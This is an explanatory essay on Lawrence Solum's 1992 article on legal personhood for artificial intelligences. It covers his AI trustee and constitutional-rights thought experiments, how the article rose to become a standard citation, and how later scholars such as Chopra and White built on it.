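# The influence of Lawrence Solum's "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" on later legal scholarship

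## What did Solum argue in 1992?

*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) is a 57-page essay by Lawrence Solum in the North Carolina Law Review on whether an artificial intelligence could become a legal person. A legal person can hold rights and owe duties under the law, as human beings and corporations do. The essay has become one of the most cited works on AI legal personhood. Solum, an American legal scholar, taught at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles when he wrote it. AI has never been his main field. The University of Virginia School of Law, where he now teaches, describes a career largely devoted to constitutional theory, procedure and philosophy.

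In 1992 no computer program came close to having a serious claim to legal status, as Solum admits in his opening lines. He was interested in a debate among philosophers and cognitive scientists over whether artificial intelligence was possible at all. Two thought experiments dominated that debate. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with the question of whether a machine answering typed questions on any subject could pass for a human about half the time. The philosopher John Searle responded with the Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and answers messages in Chinese by looking up the shapes of the characters in an English rule book. People outside think he knows Chinese, but he understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make a computer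 understand anything, because a program also works only on the shapes of symbols.

Solum thought this debate had become abstract because nothing depended on who won Turing's game, whereas a judge has to decide a lawsuit and somebody gains or loses by the decision. So he recast the philosophers' question as two imagined cases, one about an AI that manages a trust and one about an AI that claims rights under the United States Constitution, and asked which of the philosophical objections would still make a practical difference in those cases. Another reason, which he called more controversial, was that legal rules reflect practical judgments about many other matters and so can be used to check intuitions about exotic cases. Christopher Stone's 1972 article on legal rights for trees was his precedent.

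### Legal persons and moral persons

Solum took his definition from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, whose *The Nature and Sources of the Law* he treats as the classical discussion. In common speech a person is a human being, but Gray wrote that in the technical legal sense a person is "a subject of legal rights and duties". On Solum's reading, asking whether something is a legal person therefore means asking whether it can and should have a particular set of rights and duties. Corporations and human adults are both legal persons with different sets, though a legal person can usually own property, sue and be sued. Inanimate things can also hold rights. Roman temples and medieval church buildings did, admiralty courts can find a ship "guilty", and an appellate court in an Indian case of the 1920s appointed counsel for a family idol.

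Gray was critical of such cases. He saw no point in placing a duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it, and he held that calling something a person was a fiction unless it had "intelligence" and "will". Philosophers of AI were debating these qualities, among others, and Solum builds his essay on them. He uses the trust case to test for intelligence, in the sense of a capacity to perform complex actions, and the constitutional case to test for will, which he takes to include consciousness and intentionality (the capacity of thoughts and words to be about something).

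Solum distinguishes legal persons from moral persons, beings owed moral consideration for their own sake. He argues for the distinction in a footnote. American corporations have constitutional rights to free speech and due process, but it does not follow that they have equivalent moral rights. Nor does it follow from a being's moral rights that the law should enforce them, though the same facts may bear on both questions. Legislators can also make something a legal person for someone else's sake. For example, they might give a fetus legal status so that its parents can sue over an injury to it. Solum restated the distinction in his *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2004), an online guide for law students that repeats much of the 1992 passage on Gray word for word. There he adds that infants are natural persons who lack the full bundle of legal rights and responsibilities.

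### The AI trustee

In a trust, a trustee holds and manages property for the benefit of someone else. The person who sets up the trust is the settlor. Solum imagines three stages by which software might take over the trustee's work. In the first, a program helps a human trustee run many simple trusts. It places investment orders, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax returns, while the human makes the final investment decisions and reviews the rest. In the second, programs become better investors than people, and settlors start to instruct their trustees to follow the program's advice. One human can now run thousands or tens of thousands of trusts, signing papers and stepping in when, for example, a beneficiary sues. In time the program takes on much of that routine work too. In the third, a settlor names the program as trustee instead of a human. The settlor may want to save the fee,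 or to avoid the risk that a human trustee will embezzle, or overrule the program and lose money.

Under the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, natural persons, governments and corporations can serve as trustees, so a trustee need not be human. Solum does not think this settles whether the law would allow an AI to serve, because corporations act through human directors and officers. He suggests first finding out whether the AI is competent, and he starts with an easy case, a trust that leaves it very little discretion.

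The responsibility objection is that an AI could not pay compensation or suffer punishment if it breached a duty. Solum replies that the AI could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay, and the beneficiaries would then recover any losses caused by carelessness. However, insurers may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program, whereas every kind of trustee that the law now accepts can be punished in some way. Whether this matters, he argues, depends on what punishment is for. If its purpose is deterrence, the difficulty disappears, because the program he has in mind is incapable of stealing, which is if anything a reason to prefer it. If its purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, he doubts that the idea makes sense for an expert system. If its purpose is to teach the public how seriously to take a trustee's duties, it is hard to see what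 anyone would learn from a court switching off a program.

Solum's reply about deterrence works only by stipulation. In a footnote he concedes that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, such as trading on inside information obtained from other AIs. He also concedes that punishment points to "a deep problem", because people's idea of a competent human being is tied to responsibility and desert, and through them to moral personhood. He falls back on a comparison with corporations, which courts convict of crimes although it is far from certain that a corporation can deserve anything. The penalty falls on the corporation's owners, as it might on the owners of an AI.

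The judgment objection is that following rules, however elaborate, falls short of exercising discretion. Solum takes his best example from the Restatement. A settlor directs the trustee to invest in bonds of the Imperial Russian government, a revolution breaks out, and the bonds are repudiated. A court would tell the trustee to stop buying them, but a program might continue because the price had fallen. Careful drafting can provide for many such events but not all. The trust could name a human substitute for emergencies, but that helps only if the program can recognise an emergency. The job requires an ability to cope with novelty, and here Solum points to the frame problem, one of the hardest in cognitive science, and leaves open whether anyone will solve it. He makes the same argument about fairness, as when one beneficiary needs income now at the expense of what another will inherit later,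 and about litigation, where a client must judge whether to settle and whether the lawyers are wasting the trust's money. He adds that human trustees often handle litigation badly too.

Solum argued that an AI trustee would have to be able to handle novelty, fairness and lawsuits, even if its trust were simple. He could find no category in trust law for trustees of simple trusts only, so anyone with the legal capacity to administer a simple trust may administer the most complicated one. A machine that could pass Turing's test would more than meet this standard, since a questioner could always ask it about the Russian bonds. A machine that failed the test might also meet the standard, because a trustee does not need to be able to discuss baseball or cake-baking. Solum also considered a new class of limited-purpose AI trustees and saw advantages in it, mainly lower costs and less theft. But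 he would not have the law admit any that left a trust with no one to act for it whenever someone filed an unexpected suit.

Solum considers the objection that if a human stands by to take over the hard decisions, that human is the real trustee. He rejects the version that treats discretion as the essence of trusteeship, because he thinks legal concepts have no essence apart from the purposes people use them for. He replies to the practical version that an AI might run thousands of trusts and hand over a decision in only a few of them, or in none. He thinks it would be strange to say that some unidentified person who never had any contact with those trusts had been the trustee all along. He compares the AI to a friend of the settlor who agrees to run a simple trust on the understanding that someone else will step in if there is litigation. If there is none, nobody doubts that the friend was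 the trustee. The comparison is good but limited, because the friend, unlike the program, was already a legal person before the appointment.

### The AI that claims constitutional rights

Solum sets his other case in an indefinite future in which AIs hold conversations, manage factories, write best-selling romance novels and perhaps pass Turing's test. One AI claims that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, forbids anyone to own it, and a lawyer sues its owner on its behalf. The AI is claiming what Solum calls constitutional personhood, which means having individual constitutional rights such as freedom of speech or freedom from slavery. Some of these rights are easy to justify by their benefit to humans. Courts might protect what AIs say, for example, because human listeners would gain useful information. Solum puts such reasons aside and asks whether an AI should have constitutional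 rights for its own sake.

Solum takes up three objections, the first being that AIs are not human. He does not rely on the fact that corporations, which are not human either, have rights to equal protection, due process and free speech. A corporation may be only a placeholder for the natural persons who own it, so its constitutional rights do not positively support those of an AI. Some might say that the very concept of a person is the concept of a human, but he replies that the concept might change once people lived among AIs. Others might say that humans should refuse AIs these rights because granting them is against human interests. This seems to him similar to the reasoning of slave owners, but he concedes that his intuition does not refute it. If the fear is that AIs would take over, he answers that the remedy is to avoid creating them. He writes that he does "not know how to answer"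 someone whose deepest reason for protecting people is simply that they are human.

Solum gives most of his attention to the missing-something argument, which holds that some quality is essential to personhood, that no AI could have it, and that an AI that behaves as if it had the quality is only simulating it. He examines six candidates for this quality and argues that courts cannot rely on two of them. The claim that AIs lack souls rests on theology, and judges in a pluralist society must give reasons that do not depend on one religious or philosophical outlook. The secular version of that claim, which treats the mind as a separate substance, is too uncertain a basis for deciding a case. The claim that AIs lack interests, or a good life of their own, depends on what a good life is, and citizens disagree about that too deeply for a court to pick an answer.

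The other four candidates are consciousness, intentionality, feelings and free will. Solum gives consciousness weight because a being that cannot experience its life as good or bad has no ends for such rights to protect. But if consciousness is a computational property of the brain, the right computer could reproduce it, and a jury would have to infer it from behaviour and testimony, as people do with each other. The intentionality objection draws on Searle's Chinese Room, and Solum suspects that judges and jurors would be impatient with it if they dealt every day with AIs that it was practical to treat as understanding things. He leaves it to science to determine whether feelings are computational or depend on hormones and neurotransmitters. On free will, he argues that human actions also have causes, and that an action is free if it results from conscious reasoning and deliberation, which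 an AI might be capable of.

A defender of Searle can still object that a simulated earthquake shakes nothing. Solum answers that an AI of the kind he imagines could take a human's place in real dealings, as the trustee does, whereas nobody will ever ride a simulated wave on a real surfboard. He concedes, however, that behaviour is only evidence of a mind. If scientists came to understand how consciousness arises, and found that a particular AI had been programmed to produce only its outward symptoms, that finding would probably be decisive against the AI. But he thinks Searle is wrong to suppose that anyone already knows enough to rule out machine consciousness.

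The remaining objection is that AIs ought to be property because people make them. It comes from John Locke's theory that each person owns the product of his labour. Solum replies that the same reasoning would make children the property of their parents. Locke avoided this conclusion by saying that God gives children life, but Solum's answer doesn't rely on theology. He points out that scientists might one day build an exact duplicate of a human from synthetic DNA, and that this artificial person would surely not be a natural slave. So we have to decide whether AIs are persons before we can decide whether they are property. Even an AI that began as property could gain its freedom, or hold some rights while still a slave.

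### His conclusions

Solum argues that an AI's fitness to serve as a trustee depends on its competence. Whether it has an inner mental life is "simply not a useful question" in that case, and the Chinese Room is irrelevant, because a program that understands nothing in Searle's sense may still pick stocks better than a human. For constitutional rights, competence is relevant but not enough, and mental life matters. Solum expects the evidence on mental life to come from experience with AIs and from the best theories of how the human mind works. In 1992 there was little of either, so the closest he comes to a verdict is that the answer to whether AIs should have some form of legal personhood "cannot be given until our form of life gives ...", which is broad enough to cover the trustee as well. He also draws a modest lesson for cases about fetuses, patients in a permanent vegetative state and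 the higher mammals, which is that nobody yet has a fully satisfactory theory of personhood and judges should not try to decide such cases by grand theory.

Solum does not call for AI personhood, though later authors sometimes list him as an advocate. Turner (2019), in *Robot Rules*, refers to the essay as a "proposal" in a note to his chapter on legal personality for AI. But Solum recommends no statute or ruling. He says he is proposing a way of thinking about the debate over whether AI is possible. His most favourable sentence is conditional: if AIs behaved the right way, and if cognitive science confirmed that the processes behind the behaviour were relatively similar to those of the human mind, there would be very good reason to treat them as persons. Hurried readers may mistake him for a supporter because he rejects one argument after another that AI personhood is impossible.

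Later writers could use parts of the essay without caring about Turing or Searle. Probably the most useful part was Solum's distinction between competence and mental life. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, an essay in the Georgetown Law Technology Review that revisits both thought experiments, treats this distinction as his key insight and recasts it as one between legal duties and legal rights. This simplifies Solum's distinction, because a trustee holds title to property and so needs rights as well as duties. Solum also named and answered most of the objections, which gave later writers a list they could adopt, extend or dispute. The comparison with corporations is the easiest part to reuse, but it is also easy to overstate. For Solum, it shows that a legal person need not be human, but not that an AI should have constitutional rights for its own sake.

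## How did the essay become a standard citation?

Solum's essay became a standard citation mostly in recent years. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, reports that in 2021 Google Scholar listed 628 works citing it, more than half of them from 2018 to 2021. The essay therefore drew at most about twelve citations a year in its first 26 years and more than 78 a year in the next four.

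Jamie Harris wrote his history for the Sentience Institute, a research group that favours moral concern for sentient AI, to learn how earlier authors had attracted attention. He started from 294 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities, which he and a colleague had found through systematic keyword searches, and followed up their references and the works that cited them. He had no strict rules for inclusion, but was more likely to discuss a work in detail if it was academic, was in English, covered the subject in some depth and seemed to have arisen independently of the others. He also searched the full text of the 270 publications he could obtain and found the name "Solum" in 27 of them (10.0%), excluding Solum's own work. Searches for the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov each found 71.

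These numbers are rough. Harris did not check the keyword hits by hand, and a search for a surname also finds citations of that person's other work. He mentions one article, by Johnny Hartz Søraker, that cites something Solum wrote with a co-author, which cannot be the 1992 essay. He also warns that Google Scholar's lists of citing works are incomplete and that his English-language searches missed much of the writing in other languages.

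Solum posted the essay in March 2008 on SSRN, a free online repository of research papers. By July 2026, its SSRN page showed 7,392 downloads and 36,384 abstract views. People often download papers they never cite, so these figures are evidence of little more than continuing interest.

### Earlier writers on the question

In a footnote, Solum credits Christopher Stone with raising the question earlier. Stone had asked, in a footnote to his 1972 article on legal rights for trees, whether the same analysis would suit computers. "So far as I know", Solum writes, no legal thinker had asked this before Stone. Stone returned to the subject in his 1987 book *Earth and Other Ethics*, where he asked whether a robot should have standing in court and discussed the criminal liability of AIs. He was interested mainly in liability, according to Harris, and he used AI as an example of something without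 feelings or interests for which a guardian might still speak.

Other authors treated the question at greater length between 1981 and 1988. Half of a 1981 article in the journal *Futures* by Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a political scientist, is about the dangers of powerful AI. In the other half, he considered whether the law on defective products, dangerous animals, slaves, children or adults with diminished capacity might fit an intelligent robot, and he imagined a robot fully responsible for its actions. Marshal Willick, a practising attorney, asked in *AI Magazine* in 1983 how courts might decide whether computers have rights. He looked at how the law had treated slaves, fetuses, the dead and corporations, and he expected it to recognize computers as persons, perhaps soon.

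In 1985 the lawyer Robert Freitas wrote an informal piece for the magazine *Student Lawyer*. He pointed out that robots were property under existing law and argued that this might have to change as disputes over liability arose. In 1988 Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, planners for the Hawaii judiciary, argued in *Futures* that there was a strong possibility robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years. They were motivated partly by concern for robots that might come to suffer. They quoted Stone and Lehman-Wilzig extensively and drew on indigenous and Eastern thinkers who extend moral consideration to animals and even rocks.

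Harris found that Solum cited none of these four articles. Several of Solum's comparisons, including those with slaves, fetuses and corporations, were already in print, but Harris describes nothing like the trustee case in the earlier articles. The table shows Harris's figures for the four articles beside those for Solum's. The citation count for Freitas's article comes from the philosopher David Gunkel, whom Harris quotes.

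| Author and year | Published in | Google Scholar citations in 2021 | Mentions in the 270 searched publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman-Wilzig (1981) | *Futures* | 78 | 7 |
| Willick (1983) | *AI Magazine* | few | 4 |
| Freitas (1985) | *Student Lawyer* | fewer than 20 (in 2018) | 13 |
| McNally and Inayatullah (1988) | *Futures* | 82 | 11 |
| Solum (1992) | *North Carolina Law Review* | 628 | 27 |

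Solum had nearly eight times as many citations as McNally and Inayatullah, but his name appeared only about two and a half times as often as Inayatullah's in the searched publications. The figures for Freitas and Inayatullah may be too high, since the publications might have cited their other work. Even so, the difference between the two ratios is large enough to suggest that most of Solum's lead came from outside the literature on the moral status of AI.

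### Why this essay and not the others

Harris's first explanation is that Solum was a law professor writing in a law review, whereas none of the four earlier articles came from a legal academic or appeared in a mainstream law review. Gunkel had said something similar about Freitas, whose piece came out in a student magazine, under three different titles, well before robot ethics existed as a field. This explanation is plausible because people who write for law reviews look for authority in other law reviews and use many footnotes. Harris found that articles arguing from legal precedent had a median of 9 citations, against 4 for all 294 publications in the review he started from, though he acknowledges that this may only reflect different citation habits. But 628 citations is very unusual even for a law article, so the place of publication cannot be the whole explanation.

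Harris also suggests that Solum benefited from combining the remote question of personhood with more pressing questions of liability. Another possible explanation is that he wrote later than the others, when more people were interested.

Curtis Karnow's work allows a rough test of these two suggestions. Karnow, a practising lawyer, proposed in 1994 that the law recognise "electronic personalities", a legal fiction that would give people a new way to deal with each other electronically and shield the human behind each personality from some kinds of liability. He cited neither Solum nor Stone. According to Harris, Karnow's separate 1996 article on liability had nearly three times as many citations as the one on personalities, and Solum's essay had about three times as many as the two together. If those ratios are right, the 1994 article had somewhat more than fifty citations, about a twelfth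 of Solum's total.

Timing explains little, since Karnow wrote two years after Solum. Liability seems to attract citations, because Karnow's article on it was cited much more than his article on personhood. But even the liability article had only about a quarter as many citations as Solum's. The comparison is also weak because Karnow wanted to protect people who act through computers, which is a different subject from rights for the AI's own sake. Like Willick, he was also a practising lawyer, so his case can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of an academic post.

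Solum also says less about liability than this explanation might suggest. The responsibility objection takes up about four of his 57 pages. He notes in one sentence that the manufacturer of a faulty expert system may already be liable for it, and he refers readers to other articles for the details. An author looking for help with an actual product liability claim would have found little in the essay.

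Harris also considers that "legal personhood" may have sounded more pressing in a title than "rights of robots". He doubts that this mattered, because Lehman-Wilzig's wording was close to Solum's and Solum's introduction is openly hypothetical. He gives more weight to the end of the essay, where Solum connects AI to the general problem of what makes anything a person. He thinks the writing may also have helped. Solum answers objections in detail and puts passages from science fiction by Robert Heinlein, Arthur C. Clarke and William Gibson between the parts of his argument. These interludes are unusual in a law review, but nobody can test whether they won him readers.

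Harris groups Solum with Bostrom among authors who wrote little on AI rights but connected the subject to debates that interested many more people. He thinks such authors gained most of their citations from those debates. Solum later wrote other articles on AI and law, but only the 1992 essay is specifically about the rights of artificial entities.

### Who cited it

Citations of the essay began in 1993, and according to Harris some of the first were in articles on who or what should have legal standing, including one about animal rights and religious sacrifice. Solum's remarks on the borderlines of personhood were useful to authors with no interest in computers.

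Other early citations came from copyright scholarship. In 1994 the law review at Loyola, where Solum had written the essay, published an article by T. Vigderson on computer-generated works that imitate a human author's writing. Two years later R. D. Clifford asked in the *Tulane Law Review* who the true creator is when a computer program is creative. Solum had touched on copyright only in a footnote, where he wondered whether an AI that wrote romance novels would own the rights to them. He added that a national commission had treated the human user as the author in 1978, and that other scholars had challenged this. He therefore had little to offer these authors on copyright itself, and they could mainly take from him the question of whether a machine could own anything.

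Writers on contracts and software agents took up legal personhood more directly. Allen and Widdison asked in 1996 whether computers can make contracts, Barfield wrote in 2005 about the law on software agents in virtual environments, and in 2008 Calverley imagined a non-biological machine as a legal person. All three articles cite Solum, as does a 2004 paper by Samir Chopra and Laurence White. The trustee case is close to their concerns, because a program that makes a contract, like one that runs a trust, does a job that the law expects a person to do. Harris adds that several of the early citing works were later cited many times themselves. Readers of these works would have found Solum in the references, which may have contributed as much to the essay's influence as its own arguments did, although this is a guess.

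Philosophers and ethicists were slower to cite the essay. Harris found that works mainly about ethics seldom cited it, and most of those that did appeared many years later. His examples date from 2009 and 2011. Some in these fields may have learned of the legal question through Calverley, who presented papers at conferences on AI and machine consciousness. Calverley's name appears in 23 of the searched publications, almost as many as Solum's. For instance, a 2005 paper by Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues on the abuse of robots refers to Calverley on the legal status of robots.

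Harris sorted these citations by subject, not by how much each author took from the essay. A passing citation names the essay only to show that somebody has raised the question before, while a substantive use adopts, extends or disputes one of its arguments. Google Scholar counts both the same way. Turner's note in *Robot Rules* is a passing citation, and it goes on to name another theorist with a similar proposal.

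### The Georgetown essay of 2016

*From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* is a clear example of a paper that uses Solum's essay substantively. Dina Moussa and Garrett Windle wrote it in 2016 as student staff members of the Georgetown Law Technology Review. They reexamined both of Solum's imagined cases in light of deep learning, a family of methods by which a program improves its own internal model of the data it receives. One of their examples was AlphaGo, a program that had become very strong at the board game Go largely by playing against itself.

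They went further than Solum on the responsibility objection. He had worried that nobody can jail a program, and they replied that people could modify it, cut it off from the network or delete it. They also suggested that courts might judge an AI by the results of its actions rather than by how much care it had taken. On the judgment objection, they largely agreed with him about changed circumstances. A system that is excellent at one task may fail when something unexpected happens, and they cited a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot did not distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. They concluded that a trustee would need something near the full range of human intellectual abilities.

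They were more hopeful about fairness, because a program might learn moral judgment from many examples, as law students learn doctrine from cases. For lawsuits, they adopted Solum's suggestion that the AI could rely on its lawyers, and added that a system trained on case law might estimate its chances better than a human client.

On constitutional rights, Moussa and Windle drew on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he proposed after Solum wrote and which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any set of goals. If so, an AI's mind might be very unlike a human one, and a jury that looked for human-like behaviour, as Solum expected juries to do, might fail to recognise it. They also argued that a machine with no desires of its own would have no use for rights. They described a possible middle way, the Roman *peculium*, which allowed a slave limited rights to hold property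 and make contracts so that he could run a business. A similar arrangement might let an AI own capital and buy insurance. This would help with a gap in Solum's reply to the responsibility objection, since his AI had no assets to pay a premium with. They concluded that computers were much closer to meeting Solum's requirements for a trustee than to having a good claim to rights based on consciousness.

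Their account of Solum is not always reliable. In their conclusion they say that he explained why AIs should not have constitutional rights, but he set out the objections to such rights and answered most of them. They also attribute to him the idea that an AI might merely stand in for the people behind it, which he said about corporations, not AIs.

### The rise after 2017

The steepest rise in citations followed soon afterwards. Harris considers several causes for the growth of research on AI rights as a whole, including the spread of AI, news stories and the general growth of academic publishing. He doubts that news stories started the growth, since it began around 2000 and the first event that several authors mention dates from 2006. News events are a better fit for the timing of citations to Solum's essay. Most came after the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on "electronic persons",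 and 30 of the 270 searched publications mention the Parliament. But AI was advancing quickly in the same years, and the number of peer-reviewed articles about it was growing exponentially, so the dates alone are not enough to tell how much the resolution contributed. Because Solum's essay was already being cited, it would have gained citations anyway as more people wrote about AI and the law.

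## What did Chopra and White, and Gunkel, take from the essay?

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made substantive use of Solum's discussion of constitutional rights but not of his AI trustee. In 2004 Chopra taught computer science at Brooklyn College in New York, and White worked for Britain's financial regulator. Their paper for that year's European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, *Artificial Agents*, examined two cases, as Solum had. One was a claim to constitutional personhood, for which they borrowed his term and several of his arguments. The other was a contract that software makes for its user, for which they drew on writers about electronic commerce.

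Chopra and White built their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, on the contract case. The book's central proposal is that the law can treat a program as the legal agent of the person who uses it. In *The Law of Artificial Agents*, on his website, Chopra describes this as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality".

### A legal agent that is not a person

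A legal agent is someone with authority to act for another, called the principal. If an authorized sales clerk agrees to sell something, the sale binds the clerk's employer. Computer scientists also use the word "agent" for programs that act with some independence, and Chopra and White proposed that lawyers treat these programs as agents in the legal sense.

Chopra and White wanted to solve a problem in contract law. A contract normally needs two parties who agree on terms and intend to be bound by them, but when a website sells something, the seller may not know about the sale, and the program cannot be a party because it isn't a legal person. Most proposals in 2004 treated the program as a tool, so everything it did bound its operator. This is stricter than the rule for human agents, and Chopra and White expected it to seem unjust and inefficient as programs became more independent. A court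 could also find that the operator had made a standing offer to the public, as the owner of a vending machine does. Or it could apply the objective theory of contract, under which the outcome depends on what the other side could reasonably believe, not on what the operator privately thought.

If none of these is satisfactory, the next step is agency law. Chopra and White argued that something need not be a legal person to consent to a contract on another's behalf, since Roman slaves were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters. Others doubted that programs have the mental capacity to exchange promises. Chopra and White replied that a shopping website does so more reliably than the telephone clerks it replaces. They argued that a court needs no further evidence of the website's state of mind if it sends the buyer the right confirmation and updates the seller's records.

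This reply relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay in the online journal nonsite.org that opposes AI personhood, points out that Solum had used the same idea.

Agency law does not fit programs perfectly. It requires an agent to be of sound mind and to understand the nature of the act, and Chopra and White conceded that this rule would have to change. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American agency law, also defines an agent as a person. Chopra and White were therefore proposing to change American law.

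Chopra and White saw little reason to go further and make programs legal persons just to solve the contract problem. Personhood would let a buyer sue the program itself for exceeding its authority, but people seldom bring such claims against human agents. It was also unclear how to count programs, because many copies communicating with each other might be one entity or a group. A public register could settle that, at a cost. In countries whose law descends from Roman law, a legal person is also expected to have assets that creditors can claim, and they could only suggest that a program might earn some by working.

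### A mispriced laptop

Suppose a shop sets its pricing program to sell a laptop online for between $900 and $1,200, but a fault makes it sell one for $90. The shop refuses to deliver the laptop. Chopra and White worked out who would bear the loss from an erratic program under each approach, and the table applies their answers to this case.

| Approach | Does the $90 sale bind the shop? | What follows |
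|---|---|---|
| The program is a tool | Yes | The shop may recover its loss from the program's designer |
| Standing offer, or objective theory | No, if the buyer could not reasonably think the shop would agree | The buyer has no contract at that price |
| Legal agent without personality | No, because the price is outside the program's authority | The buyer cannot sue the program but may have a claim against its designer |
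| Legal agent with personality | No, for the same reason | The buyer can sue the program, which might then sue its designer |

Agency law gives a different result if the price is $850, which is still below the shop's limit but which a buyer would probably take for a discount. A principal who lets outsiders believe that an agent has authority cannot later deny that authority, so the shop would have to deliver. If the program sells for $900 on a day when it could have got $1,200, it has stayed within its instructions and the shop has simply made a poor sale.

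Solum's trustee scenario offers no such rule for outsiders. In its first stage, a program places investment orders for a human trustee. Solum asks whether the program is competent and who would compensate the beneficiaries, but not whether a mistaken order binds the trustee. In the last stage, the program is the trustee, so it has no principal to bind.

Agency law also often attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and the Law*, used this rule against what he called the Google defence, the claim that nobody's privacy suffers if only a program reads their email. If the program is the company's legal agent, the company can hardly deny knowing what the program has read.

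The scheme depends on being able to tell an independent program from an erratic one. Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, had argued that the objective theory fails once a device makes offers that its user could not predict. Chopra and White replied that a program, like a good employee, can make decisions alone and still keep within limits. Machine learning makes this position harder to maintain. Scholz (2017) points out in *Algorithmic Contracts* that businesses want algorithms that reach their goals in ways nobody foresaw, as a stock-picking program does. Someone who gives such a program only vague instructions has not clearly agreed to any particular contract. Scholz concludes that existing law would probably not enforce these contracts, and recommends treating the algorithm as an agent.

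### Where they cite Solum

Chopra and White's 2004 paper refers to Solum only in its second half. They take from him the example of the constitutional ban on slavery. They quote his reply to the objection that AIs are not human, which is that the concept of a person may differ from that of a human. They also summarise, without disputing them, his answers to the arguments that AIs lack something personhood requires and that makers own what they make.

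Two of these summaries make Solum sound more certain than he was. Chopra and White say his reply about humans and persons follows from the fact that corporations have constitutional rights. Solum thought a corporation might be only a placeholder for its owners and declined to rest his case on corporations. Chopra and White also report him as saying that every version of the missing-something argument would either fail against jurors' experience or depend on values that citizens do not share. Solum left science to determine whether a computer could have feelings and accepted that evidence of mere simulation could defeat an AI's claim.

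Solum thought there would be good reason to accept that an AI had a mind if both its behaviour and its underlying processes were evidence of one. Chopra and White disagreed. They doubted that a legal system would reject an AI for its internal architecture if it behaved in the right way, because behaviour is what affects other people. They added that Solum's test assumes we already know what real mentality is. This criticism is fair, but it does not address Solum's hardest case, an AI that its designers programmed to produce only the outward symptoms of consciousness.

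Chopra and White also gave consciousness less weight than Solum did. The law once denied legal personality to slaves and married women, who were conscious, and it grants personality to companies, which are not, so consciousness has been neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personality. But Solum gave consciousness weight only for rights that an AI would hold for its own sake, and examples such as companies and ships do not bear on those rights. Chopra and White discussed only legal personality in general, so the two positions conflict less than they first appear to.

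### Liability, punishment and discretion

Chopra and White's answers to the responsibility objection overlap with Solum's, although they do not cite him for them. Solum's AI would pay for its mistakes through insurance. Under agency law, the operator is responsible for what the program does within its authority, so the program needs no money of its own unless it becomes a legal person. The 2004 paper therefore treats the ability to hold money, pay debts and stay solvent as an important practical qualification. *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)* (Chopra, 2013) quotes the book's conclusion, which adds that principals might have to give programs capital, and that lawmakers might require registration or insurance against malfunctions.

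Solum imagined a program that was incapable of stealing and so needed no deterrent, whereas Chopra and White imagined one that would change its goals and behaviour in response to the threat of punishment. They thought that if it could also disobey its own internal commands, it might qualify as a moral person, which would strengthen its case for legal personality. They admitted that the law does not follow this principle consistently, since infants have little moral sense but are legal persons, while dogs respond to punishment and are not. Their answer covers only deterrence and leaves unresolved Solum's "deep problem" of whether a program could deserve punishment.

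The judgment objection is also much weaker under agency law. Solum asked whether a program would know to stop buying the bonds of a government that a revolution had overthrown. Chopra and White did not need a program that could always cope with such surprises, because the law can assign the loss from a failure of judgment to somebody. This works for a shopping program, which has a person or company behind it, but would not help a trust whose only trustee is a program.

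Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* has a closer answer to that problem. It distinguishes dependent legal personality, held by a company or a small child for whom other people must act, from the independent legal personality of a competent adult, who can act alone. Chopra and White thought programs might become legal persons for convenience well before they had the abilities that independent personality requires. In the abstract of a later conference talk, Chopra went further and suggested that a form of dependent personality might be possible under existing law. An AI trustee with this status could have a human representative for lawsuits and emergencies, much as Solum had considered, but the settlor would lose some of the savings that made the AI attractive.

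The book's case for personhood rests partly on relationships. Its conclusion calls personhood a "relational, organizing concept that reflects a common form of life", and suggests that programs may become persons only when people have personal relationships with them, as they might with robots that provide care or companionship. Solum had also written that the question would have to wait until "our form of life" made it urgent. The phrase is Wittgenstein's, and the 2004 paper cites another Wittgensteinian idea, so the resemblance may come from a shared debt to Wittgenstein.

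### How other scholars received the book

Solum, then at the University of Illinois, endorsed the book, calling it "important and fascinating" and "a magisterial survey" in a comment that Wallach and Allen (2011) reproduced in *New Book*, a post on their machine ethics blog. He praised its range, from liability for bots to legal personhood, but did not say that he accepted its conclusions. Chopra listed him among the expected participants when announcing an online symposium on the book, which the law blog Concurring Opinions held in February 2012.

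Most of the early contributors wrote about personhood, which Chopra called the "speculative portion" of the book. The agency proposal also received some expert criticism. Deborah DeMott of Duke University, who had drafted the Restatement (Third) of Agency, thought agency law fit programs inexactly. Kerr complained that the book relied too heavily on old categories when programs might need new ones. In *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents* (2012), Chopra replied that judges build a theory by adapting existing doctrines, and that the book was a first attempt to show how. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't show that agency is the right doctrine to adapt.

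James Grimmelmann raised a more specific difficulty in *How Law Responds to Complex Systems* (2012). Treating something as a person works only if it functions as a single entity. Officers give a corporation that unity, but a market lacks it, and nobody can punish a market. Chopra and White had seen part of this problem in 2004, when they worried about how to count copies of a program. A register would give each program a legal identity, but it would not make a loose collection of copies act as one.

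Another dispute was about the intentional stance. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, asked whether Chopra and White meant it only as a useful device or as a claim about what intentions are. Chopra answered that they meant both. *Tool or Colleague?* objects to this combination, both in Dennett and in the lawyers who use him, because treating a program as if it had intentions is different from finding that it has them. The objection does little to weaken the contract argument, which depends only on how a reasonable buyer would view what the program did. It is more serious for the personhood argument, because Chopra and White write that an artificial agent's strongest claim to legal personality is that it is an intentional system.

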